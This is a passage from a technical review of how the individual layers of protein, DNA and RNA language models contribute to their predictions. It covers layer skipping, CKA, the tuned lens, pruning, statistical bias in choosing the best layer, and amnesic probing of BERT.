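In ESM-2, skipping early layers had larger effects than skipping late ones. The difference was visible in the version with 35 million parameters, clear at 150 million, and stronger in larger versions. In the largest, with 15 billion parameters, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on later computation. DPLM, DPLM2, ProGen2 and Profluent-E1 behaved similarly, although the most influential layers in Profluent-E1 were arranged somewhat differently.

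Part of this decline follows from the design of the experiment. A change at one position can reach an untouched position only through the attention part of a later layer. No attention follows the last layer, so skipping that layer at some positions cannot affect the others, however important the layer is. Skipping the next-to-last layer leaves only one layer to carry the effect to other positions. This limit can't explain the whole pattern, because in the 48-layer version of ESM-2 a layer just past the middle still has more than 20 layers after it.

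The experiment also leaves out predictions at the skipped positions, where late layers mattered most in Llama. The results therefore show that late layers of ESM-2 pass little new information between residues, but not that deleting them would leave the model's predictions unharmed. Testing that would require skipping a layer at every position and measuring how well the model still fills in masked residues.

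All five families that do not predict the next token had a second region, among the early layers, where skipping a layer had little effect. Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers work mainly on each position separately, preparing features that become important for other positions later. They compare the pattern with a proposal by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark that text models process their input in stages. The early layers could also be redundant, with neighbouring layers doing similar enough work to compensate for a skipped one. Skipping several early layers together would help distinguish these explanations, because redundant layers should matter much more as a group than one at a time.

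### Comparing the vectors of two layers

Siji and colleagues also used CKA to measure how much the vectors change from layer to layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA to compare networks whose individual numbers do not correspond. For example, one layer may store a feature in its third number while another spreads it over fifty. CKA makes a table for each layer of how similar every pair of inputs is, then measures how well the two tables agree, so it doesn't have to match individual numbers.

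If $A$ and $B$ hold the centred vectors of the same tokens at two layers, the tables are $AA^{\top}$ and $BB^{\top}$. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives the numerator of the CKA formula in the previous section:

$$\langle AA^{\top}, BB^{\top} \rangle = \lVert B^{\top}A \rVert_F^2$$

Rotating all the vectors leaves these tables unchanged, but stretching them in one direction changes the tables, and Kornblith and colleagues wanted their measure to detect such stretching. A measure that ignored every reversible linear change would give the same value for any two layers whose vectors have at least as many numbers as there are inputs, provided the vectors are linearly independent. For ESM-2 650M, this could happen with any sample of up to 1,280 tokens.

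The late layers that had little effect when skipped also had high CKA with one another, which supports the view that they change the vectors only slightly. But CKA depends mostly on the largest differences between tokens. For example, suppose four tokens have the vectors $(10, 0)$, $(-10, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ at one layer. If the next layer sets the last two to $(0, 0)$, it erases the difference between them, yet the CKA is 0.99995. CKA can therefore be nearly perfect even when a layer has removed the feature that a probe is meant to detect.

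### Reading a prediction out of each layer

Another way to follow the computation is to ask what the model would predict if it stopped early. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, leaves out all updates after layer $l$. It feeds the vector at layer $l$ directly into the model's final normalisation and output head $W$:

$$p^{l} = \text{softmax}\left(W\,\text{Norm}(h_j^{l})\right)$$

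The head was trained on the last layer's vectors, so it may misread earlier ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in the text model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically favoured some tokens over others until the very end of the network. The tuned lens corrects for this by first passing each layer's vector through its own trained linear adapter, with weights $A_l$ and constants $b_l$:

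$$p^{l} = \text{softmax}\left(W\,\text{Norm}(A_l h_j^{l} + b_l)\right)$$

Siji and colleagues trained these adapters on about 435,000 proteins. They compared each layer's prediction with the final one in two ways. Top-1 overlap is how often both give the highest probability to the same amino acid. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p^{L} \parallel p^{l}) = \sum_{a} p^{L}(a) \log \frac{p^{L}(a)}{p^{l}(a)}$$

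Two predictions can have the same top-ranked amino acid and still diverge. If the final prediction is 90% leucine and 10% valine, and an earlier layer's is 60% leucine and 40% valine, both rank leucine first, but the divergence is about 0.23.

In most families, the KL divergence stayed level or fell slowly at first, then dropped more clearly towards the end. Siji and colleagues conclude that the top amino acid is often fixed well before the last layer, and that later layers mainly adjust the model's confidence. This conclusion does not fit the larger ESM-2 models very well, because their top-1 overlap rose most in the final layers.

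A high overlap between early-layer and final predictions is also easier to reach with about 20 amino acids than with a vocabulary of many thousands of words. Even a layer that always predicted the most common amino acid would sometimes match the final prediction by chance. Comparing the layer's overlap with the overlap from a predictor that ignores the surrounding sequence would show how much of the agreement comes from context.

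### Scoring mutations at each layer

Siji and colleagues then tested whether these early predictions are useful. ProteinGym is a benchmark of 217 deep mutational scans, and they used zero-shot scoring on all of them at every layer. For the masked and diffusion models, they masked each mutated position $i$ and compared the probabilities of the mutant and the original residue:

$$\text{score}^{\,l} = \sum_{i} \left[\log p^{l}(x_i^{\text{mutant}}) - \log p^{l}(x_i^{\text{original}})\right]$$

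If a layer gives the original residue a probability of 0.40 and the mutant 0.02, the score is $\log(0.02/0.40)$, about −3.0, so the model predicts that the mutation is unfavourable. For ProGen2 and ProGen3, the scores compare the probabilities of whole sequences. The rank correlation between scores and measurements was calculated for each scan and averaged over all 217 scans.

| Model family | Effect of skipping a layer on other positions | Zero-shot accuracy across depth |
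|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | weak in many late layers, more clearly in larger versions | rises steadily in small versions, levels off late from 650 million parameters |
| DPLM and DPLM2 | weak in late layers, most clearly in larger versions of DPLM | begins to level off even at 150 million parameters |
| Profluent-E1 | weak in late layers | most of the gain comes before the last 40% of layers |
| ProGen2 | weak in late layers, more clearly in larger versions | changes little after about half the layers, from the medium version upwards |
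| ProGen3 | weak in late layers, but no more clearly in larger versions | rises more steadily, with a weaker plateau |
| ESM3 | weak in the earliest layers, strongest around mid-depth | almost flat for the first 60% of layers, then rises |

In the larger ESM-2 models, accuracy was already high in the middle layers and improved little towards the end. Siji and colleagues also report that the first half of the layers added little at any size. If both statements are true, most of the improvement must happen within a fairly short stretch around the middle. The last layers therefore add little for this use, whereas in many supervised probes they made the scores worse.

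### ESM3 and ProGen3

To explain the late rise in ESM3, Siji and colleagues gave the model only a protein's sequence in one run and only its structure in another. The vectors from the two runs were very similar over the first 60% of layers. They then diverged sharply, at about the depth where skipping a layer began to have larger effects and zero-shot accuracy began to rise. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers bring sequence and structure into a common form, and that most of the processing of the protein itself happens later.

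The timing fits, but the similarity could have a simpler cause. It is based on the angle between the two vectors, and if all vectors at a layer share a large common component, even those of unrelated proteins will point in nearly the same direction. Comparing one protein's sequence vectors with another protein's structure vectors would test this. If they were just as similar, the early layers would not be matching sequence to structure. The ESM3 evidence also comes from a single model, because only the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is public. DPLM2 also handles structure but did not diverge in this way, perhaps because its developers started from a trained sequence model and used one output head for both kinds of input.

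ProGen3's late layers also have weak effects, but unlike in the other models, the contrast with earlier layers does not grow from the smallest version (112 million parameters) to the largest (3 billion). Siji and colleagues suggest that its mixture of experts may be the reason. They cite *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), which found that deeper text models used their layers less effectively and proposed sparsity as a remedy. Comparing ProGen3 with ProGen2 can't isolate the effect of the mixture of experts, because the two models also differ in training data.

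### Why zero-shot scores and probes favour different depths

Zero-shot accuracy usually rises with depth, while a supervised probe can predict some mutational scans best from an early layer. This is partly because a probe learns from labelled mutants, while zero-shot scoring relies on the pretraining task. For zero-shot scoring, the layer's vector must already produce suitable amino-acid probabilities when it passes through the output head.

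Siji and colleagues used the original head at every layer, without the tuned adapters, which puts early layers at a disadvantage. Suppose that when the head is applied to an early layer's vectors, it raises leucine's log-probability by 2 relative to the other amino acids. Every mutation to leucine then gains 2 points and every mutation from leucine loses 2, whatever their real effects. A probe could learn to correct for this bias. Part of the rise in zero-shot accuracy may therefore come from the vectors becoming better suited to the head, rather than from better information about mutations. Repeating the test with the tuned adapters would show how large this part is.

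The methods also use different vectors. To score a single mutation, a masked model is given the original protein with one position hidden, and the score depends on the vector at that position. A probe is usually given the average of the vectors at all positions of the mutated protein. If an early layer's averages already separate the mutants, a probe can predict well from them even though the amino-acid predictions from that layer are poor.

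### Removing a layer and retraining

In *Reaping the Fruits of LLM Pruning* (2025), Hegde, Nebel and Rahman deleted one layer at a time from two DNA models, the 12-layer DNABERT-2 and a 24-layer Nucleotide Transformer. After each deletion, they fine-tuned the shortened model to identify variants outside protein-coding DNA that affect how active a gene is. They trained on about 89,000 sequences and tested on about 8,800.

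The paper calls a layer a cornerstone if every measure of performance was at least 5% worse without it. Numbering from 0, the cornerstones were layers 7 and 11 (the last) in DNABERT-2 and layer 0 (the first) in the Nucleotide Transformer, so the models share no obvious pattern. The result for layer 11 also fits poorly with the paper's suggestion that final layers may be less influential.

Normalisation could partly explain this difference. DNABERT-2 keeps BERT's Post-LN design, while the Nucleotide Transformer uses Pre-LN, and Sun and colleagues would expect late layers to matter more with Post-LN. But the models also differ in their tokens, pretraining data and length of fine-tuning, so comparing these two models cannot isolate the effect of normalisation.

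Hegde and colleagues also deleted several layers at once. They called a layer unfavourable if removing it alone left performance unchanged or improved it.

| Model | Layers kept | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2 | all 12 | 60.07 | 71.07 |
| DNABERT-2 | 5, without the unfavourable ones | 61.16 | 70.43 |
| DNABERT-2 | only 7 and 11 | 62.16 | 67.32 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | all 24 | 64.76 | 70.70 |
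| Nucleotide Transformer | 19, without the unfavourable ones | 65.59 | 71.33 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | only 0 | 62.79 | 67.23 |

A single layer of the Nucleotide Transformer kept more than 80% of the full model's AUROC margin over chance (50%), and so did two layers of DNABERT-2. Hegde and colleagues did not test models that kept other layers instead, so this doesn't show that the cornerstone layers are special. If any one or two layers worked about as well after fine-tuning, the result would be evidence more about the task than about those layers.

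Small differences between the versions also mean little. The full Nucleotide Transformer gave the same results to two decimal places with three random seeds, which suggests that changing the seed did not make the runs independent. The paper's final comparison with other models lists different scores and layer counts for the shortened models.

Skipping a layer without retraining tests whether the existing network depends on it, while deleting the layer and then retraining tests whether the rest of the network can replace it. For instance, a layer might detect a short motif that the classifier needs. Without that layer, accuracy might fall from 80% to 60%, then return to 79% once retraining has taught a neighbouring layer to detect the motif. Someone who saw only the result after retraining would call the layer unimportant, even though the original model used it.

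How replaceable a layer seems also depends on the retraining. Hegde and colleagues used LoRA at its smallest setting, which restricts how each adapted weight matrix can change, and fine-tuned the Nucleotide Transformer for only five passes over the data. A layer that seems irreplaceable under those conditions might be replaceable with longer or less restricted training.

### Two ways to rank the layers of an RNA model

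Even with the same kind of ablation, which layer looks most important can depend on the outcome measured. In *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL*, Teng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied two 12-layer masked models of RNA. RNA-FM was trained on sequences alone. StructRFM's training also used predicted base pairs, and when one base of a pair was masked, its partner was masked too.

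Their method, REDIAL, estimates which bases touch in the folded molecule without training a probe. It changes base $i$ to each of the four possible bases $a$ and measures how far the vector $z_j$ at every other position moves, after putting all the numbers in the vectors on the same scale:

$$C_{ij} = \sum_{a} \left\lVert z_j^{(i \to a)} - z_j \right\rVert^2$$

Teng and colleagues corrected the map for positions that respond strongly to everything, then compared it with the contacts in 533 known structures. A contact score of 0 means the map predicts contacts no better than chance, and 1 means it predicts them perfectly. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, which is lower when the model predicts the sequence better.

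RNA-FM gained most of its contact information in the first six layers, while StructRFM gained most of it in the last two. Teng and colleagues found that bypassing the first six layers of StructRFM had little effect on perplexity.

They then tested combinations of StructRFM's last six layers and calculated a Shapley value for each. This is the average change in the score when a layer joins a set $S$ of the others, weighted so that every order of adding the layers counts equally. With $n$ layers and a score $v$,

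$$\phi_s = \sum_{S \not\ni s} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{s\}) - v(S)\right]$$

| Layer | Change in contact score (higher is better) | Change in perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.030 | 1.65 |
| 8 | 0.057 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.072 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 0.051 | −0.37 |
| 12 | 0.058 | −2.99 |

Layer 9 contributed most to the contact score and harmed perplexity the most. Across all six layers, the rank correlation between the two kinds of benefit is −0.03, so how much a layer helps recover the sequence is essentially no guide to how much it helps find contacts.

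The result for layer 9 also shows that a layer's contribution can differ from the information it holds. Contact maps read directly from StructRFM's first ten layers contain very little signal, yet layer 9 has the highest Shapley value for contacts. Layer 9 probably produces information that becomes readable as contacts only in the last two layers. Cho, Kim and Kim found a similar mismatch between layers in DNA models.

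Perplexity is harder to interpret when layers are bypassed, because the output head receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. RNA-FM's vocabulary has 15 symbols for bases, many of them rare. When Teng and colleagues bypassed too many layers, the head began to predict the rare symbols and perplexity rose steeply. Some of that increase may reflect a poor match with the head rather than lost information about the sequence.

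### When a nucleotide's vector settles

Researchers can also measure when a token's vector stops changing, without removing any layers. In text models, *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) defines a token's settling depth as the first layer where its prediction comes close enough to the final one. If $D_{t,l}$ measures the difference for token $t$ at layer $l$, and $g$ is a fixed threshold,

$$c(t) = \min\{\, l : D_{t,l} < g \,\}$$

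*GDTR* (Cho, Kang and colleagues) adapted this to the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2, comparing each nucleotide's vector with its normalised final vector. Splice sites settled about two layers earlier than other positions in introns and coding DNA. The difference is 0.43 standard deviations, so the groups overlap heavily. If settling depths are roughly normally distributed, a random splice site settles before a random nucleotide from the other group about 62% of the time. For enhancer-like regions, the difference was 0.19 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 55% of the time.

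They also edited the DNA. Changing the two letters GT at the centre of a donor splice site made the site settle later, while shuffling the surrounding sequence made it settle 3.18 layers earlier. They interpret this to mean that combining the motif with its context takes more layers than detecting it. Because Evo 2 reads DNA in one direction, only the sequence before the motif can have caused the earlier settling. Shuffling might also make any nucleotide settle earlier, so the same test on ordinary positions would show whether the effect is specific to splice sites.

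Even if a nucleotide's vector stops changing by layer 20, later layers can still use it to update the vectors of the nucleotides that follow. An early settling depth therefore does not mean that the later layers are unnecessary for that nucleotide.

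## How can one tell which layer is best, and by how much?

The highest-scoring layer in a profile is only an estimate of the best layer, because every score contains some error. For a reliable answer, a researcher has to choose the layer on one set of proteins and measure its gain over the last layer on another. Even then, several layers often score about equally well, and the best ones can change with the probe, the pooling method and the data split.

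### The highest of 33 noisy scores

Suppose all 33 layers of ESM-2 650M predict a property equally well, with a true correlation of 0.70. The measured scores will still differ, because a test set is only a sample of proteins. The standard error of a correlation $r$ measured on $n$ proteins is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is 0.01 for a correlation of 0.70 and 2,600 proteins. If the errors of the 33 layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest score would lie about 2.1 standard errors above the true value on average. The "best" layer would score about 0.72 and seem to beat the last one by 0.02, even though no layer is better than any other.

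The real effect is usually smaller because the errors are not independent. The same test proteins serve for every layer, and neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so a few unusual proteins tend to raise or lower many scores together. An error that all layers share can't change which one comes out on top. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$, the average inflation is

$$2.1 \times \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

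With a standard error of 0.01 and $\rho = 0.9$, this is about 0.007.

A separate test set removes the inflation. The researcher picks the layer with the highest validation score, then scores it once on proteins not used to choose it. This new score is as likely to be too low as too high. The choice can still be wrong, because noise in the validation scores may favour a layer that is slightly worse than the best one.

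Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect in models of brain recordings. They compared the highest test score at any stage $s$ of a network with the test score of the stage $\hat{s}$ that did best on validation data:

$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}$$

Choosing the layer on test data instead of validation data raised its score by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in the most extreme case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, this reversed the result of comparing the chosen layer with the output layer. However, this difference in scores, $\pi$, also includes any real loss from choosing the wrong layer on validation data. That loss could be large here, because some validation sets contain recordings from different people than their test sets, and one test set covers only four people. *Character Information in Language Models*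 (2026) found smaller differences in text models probed at twelve layers, from 0.001 to 0.019 per task.

The position of the peak can also be unstable. *Legible Failures* (2026) used a third of its data to fit the probes, a third to choose the layer and a third to report the result. In 10 of 16 text models, the chosen layer changed with the random seed.

When two layers have similar scores, it is tempting to check whether their error ranges overlap. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) concludes in this way that reading layers 23 and 24 together is indistinguishable from reading layer 23 alone. But much of the error cancels when the test examples are the same. If two scores each have a standard error of 0.01 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is

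$$0.01 \times \sqrt{2(1-0.9)} \approx 0.0045$$

A difference of 0.012 is then 2.7 standard errors, although the two layers' separate 95% ranges, each about ±0.02, overlap heavily. A better method is to resample the test proteins many times and calculate the difference between the layers each time.

*KinForm* used cross-validation, in which each of five parts of the data serves as the test set in turn. To favour layers with steady results, it ranked them by a combined score:

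$$S = 0.8 \times \text{median} + 0.4 \times \text{mean} - 0.5 \times \text{standard deviation}$$

A layer with a median and mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 0.455. A layer with a median and mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.10 scores 0.442, so it ranks lower despite its higher average. The weights were rules of thumb. The penalty for variation between folds is also questionable, since scores vary partly because some folds are harder for every layer.

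### How much "rarely the best" means

If 33 layers are equally good, the last one will come first in only one of every 33 comparisons on average. We would therefore expect to find that it is rarely the best even if the choice of layer made no difference.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that the last layer was never the best in eight combinations of text model and type of bias. Both models have 12 layers, so even if all layers were equally good, this would still happen about half the time, since $(11/12)^8 \approx 0.50$. The size of the gain is better evidence. The best layer beat the last by 0.9 to 6.0 points of AUROC. On an easier version of the task, every layer scored almost perfectly, so the choice of layer hardly mattered.

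Joeres and colleagues' results need the same care, although their models' last layers scored best more often than chance would predict. They fitted their probes on the training split, reported scores on the validation split, and describe no separate test split. The best layer's score is therefore the highest of up to 36 scores on the same proteins, while the last layer's score involves no selection.

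A rough calculation shows that this can matter for a small gain, such as the median of 0.002 for mutants of 64 proteins. If a tenth of the dataset's 117,811 sequences are in the validation split, a correlation of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.0026. With $\rho = 0.9$, picking the highest of 33 equally good layers would add about 0.0017, nearly the whole gain. The real standard error is probably larger, because mutants of the same protein are not independent.

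### Probes, penalties and scaling

Joeres and colleagues found that the best layers for linear and nearest-neighbour probes were a median of two layers apart. Two layers make up 6% of the depth of the 33-layer ESM-2, but a third of the depth of the six-layer version.

Changing the probe can also help more than changing the layer. On GB1, moving from the last layer of ESM-2 650M to the best one raised the linear probe's score from 0.706 to 0.718. Staying on the last layer but switching to a nearest-neighbour probe raised the score from 0.706 to 0.813, a gain about nine times as large.

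A probe that fails at one layer can create a false peak at another. With linear probes, ESM C 300M's best layer beat its last by 1.313 because the linear fit failed on the mainly designed proteins. With nearest neighbours, the gap was only 0.020. A single such failure would badly distort a mean over models, so a median is safer.

Regularisation reduces the risk of such failures, but one fixed penalty affects layers unequally. If the vectors at one layer are ten times smaller than at another, the probe needs weights ten times larger to make the same predictions. A ridge penalty grows with the square of the weights, so it becomes 100 times larger. Putting the features at every layer on the same scale, using only the training data, and then tuning the penalty separately for each layer makes the comparison fairer.

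### Pooling

The pooling method can affect whether the best layer is early or late in the network. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, compared the layers of 25 text models on 13 datasets. With mean pooling, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 61.1% of runs. When they used only the start marker's vector, the best layer was late in 66.8% of runs.

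Some of this contrast may come from the tasks, because the mix of tasks differed between pooling methods. But the pattern also appeared within the group of models trained to produce sentence embeddings. Their best features were at the last layer when Batra and colleagues read a single token, and at early layers when they averaged all the tokens. This makes sense if later layers gather information about the whole text into one token, while averaging can use the evidence in individual words at early layers. Most protein profiles use mean pooling, so their peaks depend on that method as well as on the model.

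*KinForm* shows how a layer chosen with one pooling method can end up being used with another. It chose layers with mean pooling, for example layer 30 of ESM-2 for the Michaelis constant and layer 26 for turnover. The final predictors also used a weighted average that gave more weight to residues likely to be in a binding site. This weighting improved the predictions, but *KinForm* did not repeat the layer search with it, so other layers might have worked better.

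The pooling method that does best on validation data can also do worse than another on new data. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* tested two ways of combining Evo 1 embeddings to predict whether bacteria resist the antibiotic ampicillin. One kept summary statistics for the whole genome, and the other recorded local patterns along it. On validation species absent from training, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached a Matthews correlation of 0.753 with local patterns and 0.148 with summary statistics. On a second group of unseen species, the summary statistics did better with most classifiers. The thesis suggests that resistance comes from compact genes that move between species in some cases, and from changes spread across the genome in others.

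### Related sequences in training and test data

Random splits can favour features that identify a protein over features that generalise. Datasets of enzyme kinetics often list the same enzyme several times with different target molecules. A random split puts some of these entries in the training data and others in the test data, so a predictor can do well by memorising the enzyme.

*KinForm* found that the better of two feature sets for predicting turnover depended on how the data were split. The full embeddings did better with a random split, but embeddings compressed to between 200 and 400 numbers did better when no protein could appear in both the training and test sets. *KinForm* compared layers only on splits of this stricter kind, so it does not show whether the best layer would also change. It could change if one layer makes individual proteins especially easy to recognise.

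Removing identical proteins still leaves close relatives in both the training and test sets. *AI Mindmeld* (2026) compared the layers of protein models using a stricter method, which grouped similar sequences into clusters and kept each cluster within one cross-validation fold. This doesn't work for some datasets. The GFP mutants, for example, all fall into a single cluster at a threshold of 40% similarity. For such data, a researcher can test on mutated positions absent from training, or on variants with more mutations than those in training.

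Joeres and colleagues conclude that the choice of data split has little effect on layer profiles. However, the pairs of tasks they compare differ in both the split and what the probe predicts. A direct test would score the same task at every layer twice, once with a random split and once with related proteins kept on the same side of the split.

### PLMSommelier

Joeres and colleagues turned their results into a software package, PLMSommelier, that searches for a good layer and removes the ones after it. By default it works as follows:

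1. It draws a random 15% of the dataset.
2. It computes embeddings at every layer and fits a simple probe to each.
3. It picks the shallowest layer that scores within 2% of the highest score.
4. It repeats the search with five random seeds and warns the user if they disagree strongly.
5. It returns a shortened model that ends at the chosen layer.

Suppose layer 20 of a 33-layer model scores 0.800 and layer 12 scores 0.786. The threshold is 0.784, so the package would select layer 12. The shortened model would run 36% of the layers.

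Joeres and colleagues report that shortened models ran up to six times faster on tasks that peak in early layers, such as GFP brightness, and at most about twice as fast on fold and solubility, which peak later. The shortened models scored up to 37% higher than the full models, and their files were 42% smaller on average.

The abstract says that PLMSommelier identifies the best layer with about 98% accuracy, but the paper does not define this figure. It could be the share of searches that found the right layer, or the chosen layer's score as a percentage of the best score. These are very different claims, and the 2% rule is designed to choose a shallower layer over the best-scoring one when their scores are close.

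The paper gives a clearer reason for choosing 15%. With ESM-2 models, a sample of this size was enough to find a layer that reached at least 95% of the best performance. This target is easy to reach on many tasks, and in the published linear-probe scores the last layer of these models reaches it in about two-thirds of cases. It is harder to reach on tasks such as GFP brightness, where only one ESM-2 model's last layer does so.

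A fixed percentage is also less suitable for small datasets. For the 190 lysozymes in the same study, a 15% sample would contain about 28 proteins, too few to compare 33 layers. Cross-validation on all the training data would be better. Users should also set their test proteins aside before running the search, or it may use some of them to choose the layer.

### A different layer for each protein

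Early exit avoids choosing a single layer by stopping at the first one whose prediction is confident enough. Across three protein models, Hart and colleagues report gains of 0.4 to 7.01 percentage points over the last layer on tasks other than secondary structure, with more than 10% less computation. Early exit can reduce computation further if it only needs to match the last layer's performance. In ESM-2, the reduction was 52% for enzyme reactions, 44% for biological process and 17% for location in the cell.

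The result depends on which prediction is used when no layer is confident enough. Methods for text usually use the last layer's prediction. Hart and colleagues got better results by using the most confident prediction from any layer, though this requires running the whole model for those proteins.

Results were reported for a range of confidence thresholds, instead of for a single threshold chosen on validation data. The largest gains are therefore the best of several results and are probably somewhat too high.

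There is also little evidence that early exit matches layers to proteins well, since it did not consistently beat the best single layer. For biological process, the confidence scores were a poor guide to which predictions were right, yet early exit still improved on ESM-2's last layer. Some of that gain may come simply from using earlier layers more often.

Hart and colleagues had a reason to expect that different proteins need different layers. They compared attention in four text models with attention in protein models of the same architectures, using 1,000 texts and 1,000 proteins. They split the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$, before attention turns the scores into weights, into three parts:

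$$w_{ij} \approx a(i-j) + b(k_j) + c(q_i)$$

The first part depends on the distance between the tokens, the second on the content of token $j$, and the third on the content of token $i$. The third part is the same for every $j$, so it does not affect where the attention goes. The ratio of the variance of $a$ to the variance of $b$ shows whether a head relies more on position or content. The table shows how much this ratio varied.

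| Architecture | Between inputs, text | Between inputs, protein | Between layers, text | Between layers, protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.49 | 1.26 | 2.97 | 7.32 |
| ALBERT | 0.29 | 0.75 | 2.04 | 2.99 |
| T5 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 1.46 | 2.57 |
| XLNet | 0.83 | 0.45 | 3.46 | 2.39 |

In three of the four architectures, the balance between position and content varied more in the protein model. XLNet showed the opposite, perhaps because its training changes the order in which it predicts tokens. Hart and colleagues suggest that a protein model has to represent complex relationships with only about 20 amino acids, so its attention must be more flexible. But they found no meaningful relationship between this balance and the layer where a protein exits, so the difference in attention does not explain why early exit works.

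### Combining all the layers

Instead of choosing a layer, a probe can learn a weighted sum of all of them, as Tenney and colleagues did with BERT. In principle this should do at least as well as the last layer, because the probe could give that layer all the weight. In practice it can do worse. Batra and colleagues compared four options on 191 combinations of text model and task, using the start marker's vector:

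| Features | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best single layer, chosen by its evaluation score | 0.715 |
| Single layer, chosen without labels | 0.697 |
| Last layer | 0.692 |
| Learned weighted sum | 0.683 |

The weighted sum can reproduce the last layer by giving it all the weight, so the sum's lower score suggests a problem in learning the weights rather than a lack of useful features. The score for the best single layer is also slightly inflated, because Batra and colleagues chose that layer after seeing the results.

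A plain average of layers has no weights to learn. Joeres and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and Jha in which the average of the middle to final layers predicted the function of kinases, a family of enzymes, better than the last layer did. But layers with larger vectors dominate an average unless the user rescales them first. Combining layers up to the last one also requires running the whole model, so it saves no computation.

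### Choosing without labels

The label-free choice in the table above comes from Batra and colleagues' Stable Geometry Index. The index adds measures of how a layer's vectors spread out, such as how many directions they use, to a term that favours layers at about 80% of depth. Across 383 tests on text encoders, the layers it chose scored 1.20 points higher than the last layer, while the best layers scored 3.00 points higher. It chose the best layer in 28.5% of tests, and the last layer was the best in 23.5%.

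Without the term for depth, the gain fell to 0.73 points, so a good part of the method's success depends on the depth at which text models usually perform best. That is a weak basis for using the method on protein models, whose best layers range from early to last. Joeres and colleagues also found that the shape of the vectors did not predict the best layer in protein models.

The thesis on antibiotic resistance chose a layer of Evo 1 by another label-free rule, taking the deepest one with stable vectors. It ran 300 stretches of bacterial DNA through the model and repeated the measurements with ten random seeds. The vectors pointed in the most varied directions at layers 9 and 10, where they used about 1,600 dimensions. At layer 11, the variety of directions and the number of dimensions used both dropped sharply, a few tokens developed very large vectors, and the results began to differ between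 seeds. The thesis therefore used layer 10.

Rounding may contribute to the break at layer 11 in Evo 1, which runs in bfloat16, a fast but imprecise number format. Near 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.008 apart, but near 1,000 they are 4 apart, so adding 1 to 1,000 gives 1,000. Small updates to a very large value can therefore disappear. However, each number in a vector has its own scale, so one large value does not make the small ones less precise. Rounding alone may not explain the break, and repeating the measurements with more precise numbers would show how much it contributes.

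The same break appeared with repetitive and random DNA, so it comes from the model rather than the biology of the sequences. The rule therefore helps avoid layers that are numerically difficult to work with, but it cannot show which of the remaining layers best predicts resistance. The chapter in which layer 10 is chosen does not compare predictions across layers. Brixi and colleagues chose block 3 of Evo 1 based on its accuracy in finding exons. Some deeper layers might also become usable if the tokens with very large vectors were removed or the features were rescaled.

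### What to report

- The number of layers, how the study numbers them, and where in the block it reads the vectors. *KinForm*, for instance, counts 34 layers in the 33-layer ESM-2, presumably because it includes the starting vectors.
- The score at every layer, along with the probe, pooling method, scaling and penalty.
- Which data the researchers used to choose the layer, and its score on test data that they did not use for any choice.
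- The gain over the last layer, with an error range for the difference itself.
- All the layers that score about as well as the best one, which can be most of the network, as in some single-cell models.
- Results with a second probe and, for whole-sequence tasks, a second pooling method.
- How similar the training and test sequences can be.
- The scores of a randomly initialised copy at the same layers, and of simple features such as k-mer counts.

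## When does a layer-wise result support a claim about mechanism?

A high probe score at layer 10 shows that a property can be read from that layer, but doesn't show that the network computes or uses it there. Skipping the layer tests only whether the output depends on the layer as a whole. To find out whether the output depends on a particular property, researchers need to make more targeted changes inside the network.

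Suppose a layer holds two numbers for each protein, $p$ and $q$, and the remaining layers output $3q$. A linear probe can decode $p$ perfectly, but the remaining layers don't use it, so setting $p$ to zero in every protein leaves the output unchanged.

### Erasing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran this kind of test on BERT-base, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. They erased grammatical properties from the vectors and measured how well the model could still predict words:

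1. They fitted a linear classifier that predicts the property from the vectors.
2. They removed the directions that the classifier relied on. For a single direction $w$, this replaces each vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

3. They repeated both steps until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. They passed what was left of the vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words.

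As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the results for the last layer on unmasked text, where BERT predicts 94% of the words correctly before any directions are removed. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Always guessing the most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
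|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, fine | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

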